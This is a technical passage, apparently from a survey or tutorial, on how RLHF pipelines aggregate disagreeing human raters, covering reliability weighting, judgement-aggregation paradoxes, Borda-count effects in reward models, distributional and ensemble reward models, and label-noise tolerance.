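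The difference is large, but the amount of data may explain part of it, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings and at most 1,761 merged ones. Lower toxicity is also a questionable measure of whether disagreement survived training. Raters disagreed about whether some answers were toxic, and a policy that avoids anything like those answers hardly reflects the view of the raters who found them harmless.

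### When several answers are acceptable

Making raters choose between two answers can also create disagreement when they would accept either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge each answer on its own. There were 107 prompts with three answers each, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

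On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had approval from two or more raters. A method that keeps only the most approved answer would label the others as rejected. Chua and colleagues think the discarded answers reflect coherent local, practical or cultural points of view, and the raters' written reasons support this in some cases.

Two or more answers won majority approval on 79% of prompts. This shows that raters accept many answers, but it is weaker evidence that they share points of view. Raters accepted 65% of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers.

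The answer in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, yet a majority of raters approved of them on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. Tie-breaking could explain the uneven wins. Ties for first place are common with three raters, and if a program always gave ties to the first answer listed, A would win about 56 prompts even if the answers in all three positions were equally acceptable.

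The study trained no model, so it doesn't show whether separate approvals make better training data. They would at least let a developer distinguish pairs where raters accept both answers from pairs where raters disagree. The developer could then count a pair as a preference only when raters accept one answer and reject the other.

### Weighting raters by how reliable they seem

If some raters are careless, it seems wasteful to give them all an equal vote. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each rater's reliability without knowing the right answers. In its simplest form, it works like this:

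1. Guess the right label for each item from the majority.
2. Score each rater by how often they match these guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving reliable raters more weight.
4. Repeat until the labels and scores stop changing.

In the example, raters 1 to 3 match the majority on all four pairs, while raters 4 and 5 each match it on two. Someone who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, so both lose almost all their weight. This is correct for rater 5, but rater 4 made no mistakes and loses their vote for having a different taste. The method works when raters disagree because of carelessness or uneven skill, but it discards the views of minorities whose preferences are consistently different.

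Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build this idea into policy training. They assume that each pair has one true preference and estimate the probability $w$ that a rater's label matches it:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the rater's estimated reliability and $p$ is the probability that the policy being trained currently assigns to the rater's choice being right. Training moves the policy towards the rater's label with weight $w$ and away from it with weight $1-w$. Suppose a rater is 90% reliable. If $p$ is 0.5, $w$ is 0.9. If $p$ is 0.05, $w$ falls to 0.32, and training mostly moves the policy away from the rater's label. So if a policy already strongly favours long answers, a reliable rater's preference for a short answer can train it to favour long answers even more.

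They tested the method on MultiPref, with codes for its 227 raters, and scored the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI evaluator compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. After correction for the evaluator's bias toward long answers, DPO with the method won 41.1% of comparisons on one base model, compared with 36.7% for plain DPO. On another base model, the rates were 31.8% and 28.8%.

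But Cao and colleagues' largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came on data with no information about raters, where they treated every label as coming from one imaginary person. That gain can't have come from telling good raters from bad ones. Discounting labels that are unlikely under the policy may explain much of the improvement.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, call their version Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). For each rater, they estimate how often that person says "A", "tie" or "B" when the true preference is each of the three. They then infer the most likely true preference for every pair, drop the inferred ties, and give the remaining pairs a weight that depends on how far the reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, and at the setting behind their main DPO result on MultiPref,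 the weights are:

| Vote | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.51 |

A 3–2 pair still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one. The weight also doesn't change the target. A soft label of 60% trains the model towards a gap of 0.41, whereas a weight of 0.51 keeps widening the gap with about half the force. For a single pair, weighting leads to the same result as a majority label, only more slowly. The weight matters when pairs push the model in different directions or training stops early.

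Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with an unweighted vote, using three training methods, two base models, and data from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. AI evaluators scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them significantly, and lowered the other four. With DPO on one model, it raised the length-corrected win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Some of the biggest gains came where training on the unweighted vote had made a model worse, and RGPO only reduced the damage. With one method on HelpSteer2, a model's raw win rate fell from 31.6% to 12.3% with the unweighted vote, but only to 25.6% with RGPO.

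Much of RGPO's benefit seems to come from which pairs it keeps and which answer it labels the winner. It dropped 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, while the plain vote dropped 12%. Without the agreement weights, RGPO still reached 37.5%, compared with 38.3% for the full method. With the weights but without the reliability estimates, it reached 35.8%. Dropping the pairs on which raters said they were least confident gave 36.1%. A fairer comparison would be with a filter that drops as many pairs as RGPO does but chooses them by vote margin alone.

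The HelpSteer2 results raise the same doubt as the imaginary single rater. The dataset has no codes identifying its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each score's position in the list as if it identified a person. They point out that the first three positions tend to have higher scores, while the next two tend to have larger gaps between answers. But the fourth and fifth raters saw only disputed items, so the pattern may reflect harder items instead of different people. In MultiPref, which does have rater codes, the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to raters who had judged very few pairs, so it would be wrong to dismiss someone because of such a score.

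### Keeping track of who voted

A developer who keeps each vote with its rater's ID discards nothing. Over more pairs, the developer would see that rater 4's dissents all concern length, while rater 5's follow no pattern. This method works well when raters differ consistently, and it helps reveal raters who interpret a criterion in their own way. However, a model needs many votes from each rater. MultiPref has about 180 per rater on average.

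In the study by Ali and colleagues, each person rated five answers, so the researchers could only compare groups. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and a policy trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than one trained on men's. Yet Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity. Most of the disagreement was between people in the same group, so replacing each rater's identifying code with a group label would remove the information needed to model it.

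### When each part passes but most raters reject the whole

Fine-grained feedback adds a problem that better raters can't remove. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both relevant and factual, and three raters judge it:

| Rater | Relevant? | Factual? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each rater's judgements are consistent, but if the developer takes a majority on each criterion, the answer passes even though two of the three raters would reject it.

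Legal scholars met this problem in courts with several judges. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to Kornhauser and Sager, who described it in 1986 as the doctrinal paradox, though earlier versions appeared in 1922 and 1952. In the standard example, most judges find that there was a valid contract and most find that the defendant broke it, but most also find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit formalised the problem mathematically in 2002, and the general version is now known as the discursive dilemma. It gave rise to the literature on judgement aggregation, which includes a similar case in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010), where voters will deploy a network protocol only if it is both secure and scalable. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) include labelling training data among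 the points in AI development that need this kind of theory.

The conflict can be common. If three raters each independently approve each criterion 80% of the time, it arises on about 10% of answers with two criteria and 35% with six.

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes two basic solutions. In the premise-based procedure, the group votes on the criteria and derives the verdict from the results. In the conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the verdict. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes that the conclusion-based procedure is stricter, because anything that passes it would also have passed a vote on each criterion. But it leaves the criteria without collective labels. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that a verdict alone may be enough in law. It defeats the purpose of fine-grained feedback,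 because each reward model needs labels for its own criterion.

The choice between voting by criterion and voting on the verdict depends partly on why the raters disagree. If raters 2 and 3 each made a mistake, voting by criterion corrects both, and the answer deserves to pass. If they have settled and different standards, two out of three users like these raters would be dissatisfied with the answer, and the verdict vote reflects that better.

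A third family of methods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls distance-based procedures, looks for the consistent set of labels closest to the raters' judgements. These methods don't settle this example, because three sets of labels are equally close. Passing the answer, calling it relevant but false, and calling it factual but irrelevant each contradict four of the raters' nine judgements.

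A designer can instead require more than a bare majority on each criterion. If more than three quarters of raters approve an answer on each of two criteria, fewer than a quarter object on each, so fewer than half object to anything and most accept the whole answer. With $k$ criteria, the share approving on each must exceed $1 - 1/(2k)$ to guarantee this. For six criteria that is about 92%, a threshold that would reject many answers most raters like.

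Soft labels don't avoid the problem. Two thirds of the raters call the answer relevant and two thirds call it factual, so the share who approve it on both counts could be anywhere from one third to two thirds. Multiplying the two shares gives 44%, but the true figure is 33%. The developer has to ask for an overall verdict as well, or keep rater codes that show who approved both. Even codes would not have been enough in Wu and colleagues' scheme, because a rater who marked text as irrelevant never checked whether it was true. Rater 3's view on the facts would be missing, and the vote on them would be tied at one to one.

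### Test labels that follow the majority

The choice of label also affects how well each method appears to work. If a test set contains pairs like pair 4 and treats the majority's choice as correct, a reward model that gives A a probability of 100% scores 100%, and so does one that correctly predicts a 60/40 split. The test gives no credit for predicting the disagreement. A model that predicts each rater separately scores lower, because each correct prediction that rater 4 will choose B counts as an error. Singh and colleagues object to such accuracy scores because they can penalise justified uncertainty. Their KL divergence measure, however, favours soft-label training because it rewards what that training aims for.

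Cao, Huang and Lin used AI evaluators to judge their policies, and the verdicts stand in for a single shared preference. A developer can't tell from a higher win rate with such a judge whether a particular rater would be more or less happy with the new policy. To find out, the developer needs test items that keep each person's vote.

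## Training a reward model on contested judgements

Soft labels keep the split between raters in the training data, but the usual reward model still gives each answer a single score. For one pair of answers, the scores can match the vote. For example, a gap of 0.41 represents a 60/40 split. With three or more answers to a prompt, there may be no set of scores that matches every vote, so training produces scores that only approximate the votes.

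### What one score learns from a divided population

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* how training a reward model combines conflicting judgements. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model does not see, such as who the rater is or which criterion they had in mind. They prove that a reward model trained on enough comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer. The proof assumes that developers draw the pairs uniformly and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

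The usual loss has this effect because, at its lowest point, each answer's score $r_a$ satisfies

$$\sum_b \text{logistic}(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b P(a \text{ over } b)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for answer $a$, and the right side adds up the answer's actual win rates. An answer with more total wins must therefore get a higher score. But only the totals have to match, so the model can be wrong about every individual pair.

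The next table adapts an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). Two equal-sized groups of raters compare three answers. The numbers show how satisfied each group is with each answer, and raters always choose the answer that satisfies them more. The last two columns follow from those choices.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average satisfaction | Average win rate | Learned score |
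|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 75% | 0.76 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% | -0.76 |

X gets the highest score although Y satisfies people more on average. Y scores lower because group 1's slight preference for Z over Y (2 against 1) counts as much as group 2's strong preference for Y over Z (9 against 2). The model also predicts that 68% of raters will prefer X to Y, when the raters are actually evenly split.

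Adding answer Z breaks a tie between X and Y, even though Z is no rater's favourite. In the original example, where raters sometimes choose the answer they like less, Y narrowly beats X when they are the only two answers, and adding Z puts X ahead. An answer's score therefore depends on which other answers the developer happened to sample.

Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small simulation. Each answer was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's satisfaction equalled that number. From 0.8 upwards, satisfaction was twice the number for half the population and zero for the other half, so the average still equalled the number. The learned scores followed the Borda count, not the average. An answer at 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.50 and an answer at 0.7 has 0.80, so the model scores the 0.7 answer higher, even though it satisfies people less on average.

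This can seriously harm a minority that has a lot at stake. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer (satisfaction of 1, against 0.5 for the alternative) that the other 10% find offensive (-10 against 0.5). Average satisfaction is -0.1 for the offensive answer and 0.5 for the alternative, but the offensive answer has the higher Borda count.

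Average satisfaction may also be the wrong target. Using it requires assuming that one person's 9 is equal to another's, and it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme feelings, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. Borda count limits that influence, but developers who train a reward model in the usual way get this voting rule without having chosen it. One of its known weaknesses is that raters can gain by lying. If group 2 claimed to prefer Z to X, X would lose its lead and all three answers in the table would tie.

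### How reward models score contested pairs

In practice, a single reward model scores answers to thousands of prompts, most of which come with only two answers. The theory does not predict how large a gap the model will put between the scores of two answers that divide raters. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained some models on the majority label and others on every rater's label as a separate example.

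A model that recognised disagreement would put only a small gap between contested answers, as it should when most raters call a pair a tie. Instead, Zhang and colleagues found that the gaps on contested pairs resembled those on agreed pairs, even after training on every vote. One of their models for HelpSteer2 learned to predict the scores raters gave, using majority labels. Its average gaps were:

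| Kind of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 1.57 |
| Contested, raters strongly prefer opposite answers | 1.34 |
| Contested, all | 1.22 |
| Agreed tie | 0.86 |

"Resembled" is a little strong, because the gap for contested pairs overall was about halfway between the gaps for agreed preferences and ties. But the gap was larger when raters disagreed more strongly, the opposite of what a developer would want.

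Training on every vote made the Bradley-Terry models less confident in general, including on pairs where raters agreed. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning on agreed pairs and 66% on ties. With every vote included, these figures fell to 67% and 58%.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure whether a reward model can detect contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more likely to be contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. For this test, a pair counted as contested only if raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

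With a one-score model, the natural rule is to flag a pair as contested when its two responses get similar scores. This rule did slightly worse than chance with the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, scoring 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every vote hardly changed these results. With NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, the rule scored only 0.400 on MultiPref.

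A value below 0.5 means that contested pairs tended to have larger gaps than agreed ones, possibly because contested pairs often differ in some obvious way, such as length in the 356-word and 53-word answers about necklaces. If the reward model has learned that most raters like detail, it will give large gaps to the same pairs on which other raters disagree with the majority.

### Predicting a spread of scores

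A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer, so it can represent an answer that some raters love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two forms, one that predicts a mean and a variance and another that predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

They tested both on Anthropic's conversation data, where raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model did not know which half a pair came from. From the predicted spreads they calculated

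$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{\text{Var}(\mu) + \text{average } \sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance that the model predicts for an answer. This is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The model had detected that something was dividing the judgements.

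The researchers also tested whether the predicted spread could help a reward model reject harmful answers. They took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard model trained on all the data did so 25.1% of the time. The model with fixed scores did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers by their average score, but only 13.4% of the time when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of the predicted spread. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two percentage points below the standard model. The result is useful, but the disagreement in this dataset came from applying two criteria to separate halves of the data, which is a cleaner division than most disagreements between people.

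#### The mean-and-variance model step by step

Zhang and colleagues changed the training so that the model also learns from ties and from how strongly raters prefer an answer:

1. The model gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. It treats the scores that raters would give the answer as a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
2. It works out the distribution of the difference between answers A and B. This is also normal, with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores, since a rater who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. In training, the researchers set $\rho$ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, times a constant between 0 and 1.
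3. It cuts the curve into labels. A difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of raters who would choose that label.
4. The loss is the KL divergence between the predicted shares $p_k$ and the real ones $q_k$, which is $\sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$.

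Suppose two pairs both have equal means, but the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 for one pair and 2 for the other. The model then predicts:

| Standard deviation | Strongly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Strongly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

A one-score model would give the two responses in each pair the same score, although most raters are indifferent about the first pair and nearly half have strong views about the second.

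To detect contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculate $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$ and flag the pairs with the lowest values. They choose $\lambda$ on separate data. They also train a five-class model to predict how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and flag answers for which both 1 and 5 are likely. This model requires scores for individual answers, which only HelpSteer2 has.

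| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five classes | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

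The new loss improved the detection of disagreement without reducing accuracy. The five-class model detected disagreement best, but its accuracy was about two points lower. The 2023 loss, which uses only the winner of each comparison, had poor accuracy here. It had matched a standard model on Anthropic's data, so it may work less well with small datasets or many ties.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. If the detector's scores for agreed and contested pairs follow bell curves of equal width, it has to flag about 34% of agreed pairs to catch half of the contested ones. With 11% of pairs contested, as in MultiPref, only about 15% of the flagged pairs would be contested. The test set is also small. If it had the same share of contested pairs as the full data, it contained about 55 contested pairs from MultiPref and 75 from HelpSteer2, which gives these AUROC values a margin of error of roughly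 0.08.

The comparison in the table makes the new model's gain on MultiPref look bigger than it is. Reversing the rule, to flag pairs with large gaps as probably contested, raises Nemotron's result there from 0.400 to 0.600, which is almost as good as the new model's, without any training. However, a developer would have to choose the direction on other data, and on HelpSteer2 the reversed rule would give the one-score models only about 0.51 to 0.52.

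#### Ordinal scores

A bell curve has one peak, so it fits badly when raters form two opposed camps. A model that predicts a probability for each score can have two peaks, which may be why the five-class model detected more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds on the same idea. The reward model keeps the language model's original output layer and reads off the probability of each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that the chosen answer wins is

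$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \sum_s p_{\text{chosen}}(s) \sum_{t<s} p_{\text{rejected}}(t)$$

which adds up every combination in which the chosen answer has the higher rating. Training raises this probability. It is nearly the formula that Siththaranjan and colleagues used for their fixed scores, except that theirs counted equal ratings as half a win. An optional extra stage uses labels of good, normal or bad to tie the ratings to absolute quality.

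The 32-billion-parameter version averages 74.2% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 69.9% for the best DeepSeek baseline. The base models also differ, so the method may not explain the whole difference. In these benchmarks, one answer in each pair is labelled as better, so the scores don't show whether the two peaks appear where raters disagree.

A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer may not reliably identify which answers divide raters. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model can fit this vote with A as the divisive answer, giving A a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 1, and B always a 3. It can fit the vote equally well with B as the divisive answer, giving B a 70% chance of a 1 and a 30% chance of a 5, and A always a 3. The vote on this pair is not enough to determine which answer is divisive.

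### What comparisons leave open

The same kind of ambiguity affects every method in this section, because several descriptions of the raters can produce identical votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average satisfaction from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

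Asking raters to repeat their votes can help if their choices vary more when they care less. In the three-answer example, if choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater from group 1 picks Z over Y 73% of the time, because the difference is 1, while a rater from group 2 picks Y over Z 99.9% of the time, because the difference is 7. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, use this pattern to rank language models by average satisfaction. With a simple averaging method, halving the smallest difference in average satisfaction between two models can quadruple the number of repeats needed from each user on each task. Their better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time the difference halves, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

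These results require that the developer knows how wavering relates to strength of feeling and that a person's repeated votes are independent. Someone with a mild but perfectly steady preference for long answers would seem to feel strongly about them. Repeated votes are also hard to get. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

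**Types of rater.** Take two populations with three answers:

| Population | Half the raters rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | Z, Y, X |
| 2 | Y, X, Z | Z, X, Y |

In both populations, raters split 50/50 on every pair, even though Y is nobody's favourite in the first and X is nobody's favourite in the second. If every vote comes from a different person, no number of pairwise votes can distinguish the populations, but rankings of all three answers would. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves the general result on rater types mentioned at the start, which holds even with infinitely many raters if each gives only limited data. Developers who collect rankings should therefore store them whole, even if they also split them into pairs for training.

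**The scale of a spread.** Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A wins 76% of the time, and still does if all four numbers double. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that win rates therefore cannot determine the scale of the means and spreads in a model like the one from 2023. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, the votes would also allow a different scale for each prompt. A larger predicted spread on one prompt than on another may therefore be poor evidence that the first prompt divides people more. The model by Zhang and colleagues has less of this problem, because its fixed cut-offs between ties, slight preferences and strong preferences set a scale.

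Fang and colleagues add two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. For each answer, suppose the developer knows what share of people would put it above each threshold, and that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on a standard bell curve with those shares below them. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2} \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are -1 and 1, and 84% of people put an answer above the lower one and 16% above the upper one. Then $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is -1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Training adds a loss for predicting the threshold labels to the usual soft-label loss.

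The method's weak point is the source of its labels. Existing datasets rarely say whether an answer is good, normal or bad, so Fang and colleagues take scores from another reward model or an AI evaluator and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles. But a single score only places an answer above or below a threshold, while the proof requires the share of people who would place it there. The model may therefore learn how predictable those scores are rather than how much people disagree. The researchers report better reward models and policies on four datasets with contested pairs, but that could be true even if the spreads do not describe the raters. Asking a few raters per answer for threshold labels would test the idea better.

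### Matching the split with several reward models

A developer can train several reward models that each rank one response above the other, instead of one model with a spread of scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted ensemble of reward models whose preferences are split in the same proportions as the raters'. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. The method needs several votes per pair but no rater codes or demographic groups.

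The method builds the ensemble one model at a time. The first model trains on soft labels. If it scores A above B on the pair that raters split 70/30 in favour of A, the ensemble gives A 100% of the vote, 30 points too many, because it contains only this model. The second model trains on the remaining errors, so training pushes it to score B above A on this pair. The method then adjusts the weights of all the models to bring the votes closer to the real split, and repeats the process.

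Halpern and colleagues fitted up to eight models, each based on Llama 3 8B, to four datasets. Two of the datasets were MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and one of the other two had scores from models instead of human raters. Two to four models were enough to match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that always takes one side. Adding models beyond about six helped little.

That comparison favours the ensemble because a model that can predict only 0% or 100% has a squared error of at least 0.09 on a 70/30 pair. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 70% through the size of the gap between its two scores, so the result doesn't show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than one model trained on soft labels. The case for the ensemble rests on how the policy is then trained, because a policy that maximises a single score may hardly ever write the minority's answer,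 however small the gap.

The number of raters also limits the test. If the true split is 60/40 and only four people vote, the observed share varies so much that even a perfect ensemble would have an expected squared error of 0.06.

A model in the ensemble does not represent a group of people. The model that agrees with 30% of raters on a question about diet may agree with a different 30% on a poem. Halpern and colleagues say they do not try to recover hidden groups, because infinitely many populations fit the same votes. The ensemble also cannot show what share of people would rank an answer first among three, as the two populations above illustrate.

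### How much random error a reward model can tolerate

Reward models can learn from very noisy labels if the errors are random. Suppose a share $e$ of all votes flips by chance. A vote share $p$ then moves towards one half, and its distance from one half shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2e$:

| Votes flipped | 90/10 pair becomes | 60/40 pair becomes | Votes needed to see the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90/10 | 60/40 | 1× |
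| 20% | 74/26 | 56/44 | about 3× |
| 30% | 66/34 | 54/46 | about 6× |
| 40% | 58/42 | 52/48 | 25× |

As long as fewer than half of the votes flip, neither the majority nor the order of the Borda counts changes, so with enough data the reward model would rank answers exactly as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove something similar for noise in people's satisfaction. The learned ranking matches average satisfaction if the noise has the same distribution for every answer, is independent between answers and is not too unusual in shape.

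Random errors still matter because no project has unlimited votes, so cleaning the data can still help, as it did for Skywork-Reward-V2. Errors also shrink the score gaps between answers. A pair that splits raters 90/10 has a gap of 2.20, but randomly flipping 20% of the votes reduces it to 1.05, which weakens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A test that only checks which answer scores higher will not detect this.

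A researcher can measure a reward model's tolerance of label errors by flipping some of the training labels at random and checking whether the model still predicts the original labels. This test does not measure how the model handles raters who want different things, because a 60/40 vote looks the same whether 40% of the votes are random errors or 40% of people firmly prefer the other answer. A model that predicts the majority answer has correctly ignored the errors in the first case but overruled 40% of the population in the second. A model that withstands random flips better may also disregard a consistent minority more easily.

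Systematic disagreement is also concentrated in particular kinds of pairs. Flipping 20% of all labels at random doesn't reverse the majority preference for any kind of pair. But if the same number of flips all fall on one quarter of the data, such as pairs that differ mainly in length, 80% of the labels in that quarter are reversed. The model will learn the reverse preference for those pairs, though its overall accuracy may still look acceptable.

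### Checks before using the model

A developer can find most of these problems on held-out pairs that have at least four or five votes each, stored with rater codes.

- **Compare gaps by kind of pair.** Calculate the average gap separately for agreed preferences, agreed ties and contested pairs. If contested pairs look like agreed preferences, the policy will receive a clear instruction where raters gave none.
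- **Compare predicted shares with real ones.** Among pairs for which the model predicts 70%, about 70% of votes should go to that answer. This should also hold within each topic and within pairs where one answer is much longer. An overall match can hide overconfidence on one kind of pair and timidity on another.
- **Score the model against each rater.** Accuracy for individual raters shows whether the errors fall on everyone equally or mostly on the same people. For groups with too few votes per person, the developer can pool raters who disagree with the majority on the same kind of item.
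- **Change the pool of answers.** Retrain without the weakest answers and see whether the ranking of the good ones changes. If it does, the scores depend on what the developer happened to sample, as they did with X, Y and Z.
- **Give any detector of contested pairs a simple rival.** Rank the same pairs by difference in length, and by the gap of a one-score model in both directions. A distributional reward model that can't beat these rules isn't worth its extra complexity for this purpose.
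- **Check spreads against repeated judgements.** Wavering can widen a spread too, so the developer should run the earlier comparison of the two disagreement rates on a sample of items with wide spreads.

The last check can be biased when there are few votes. Saravanan and colleagues show that estimating the split from a small panel understates the settled part of disagreement. Two raters disagree half the time on an evenly divided item, but a developer who estimates the share $p$ from five votes and calculates $2p(1-p)$ will get 40% on average. Counting how often pairs of different raters actually disagree avoids this error.

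## Training the language model against several rewards

Wu and colleagues trained their language model against all three of their fine-grained reward models at once. In ordinary RLHF, PPO receives one score for the whole answer, assigned to its last token (a word or piece of a word). In their version, PPO also receives rewards at earlier tokens.

### How the rewards add up

The reward for the token at position $t$ is

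$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}$$

Here $k$ is a category of error and $j$ is a segment of the answer. A segment is a sub-sentence for relevance, a sentence for facts and the whole answer for completeness. $T_j^k$ is the position where the segment ends. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so a segment's reward applies only at its last token. $R_k$ is the reward model's score and $w_k$ is the category's weight. The last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, calculated for each token $a_t$ given the preceding text $s_t$.

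The relevance and factual models score a segment +1 if they detect no error and -1 otherwise. The completeness model's score has no fixed range. Wu and colleagues set the weights at 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The table applies these weights to the earlier answer about the Eiffel Tower, with an assumed completeness score of -0.4 because the answer omits the height.

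| Part of the answer | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889. | +1 | +1 | | 0.80 |
| Engineers built it for the Paris Olympics. | +1 | -1 | | -0.20 |
| The city is also known for its bakeries. | -1 | +1 | | 0.20 |
| Whole answer | | | -0.4 | -0.12 |

The total is 0.68 before the drift penalty. If the relevance model classified the bakeries as acceptable background, that sentence would score 0.80 and the total would be 1.28, so one changed relevance judgment moves the total by 0.6. At the drift penalty that Wu and colleagues used for long answers ($\beta = 0.3$), the ideal policy would then write the answer $e^{0.6/0.3}$, or about 7.4, times as often relative to the alternatives. With two changed judgments, it would write the answer about 55 times as often. The training answers had about 5.4 sub-sentences each, and a longer answer has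 more places where either judgment is plausible.

The verdicts also leave out how confident the relevance model was. A sub-sentence that the model gives a 55% chance of being acceptable gets the same +1 reward as one with a 99% chance. A developer could instead set the reward to twice the probability minus one, which would give the first sub-sentence 0.1 and the second 0.98. Background that the model is unsure about would then have much less influence on the policy.

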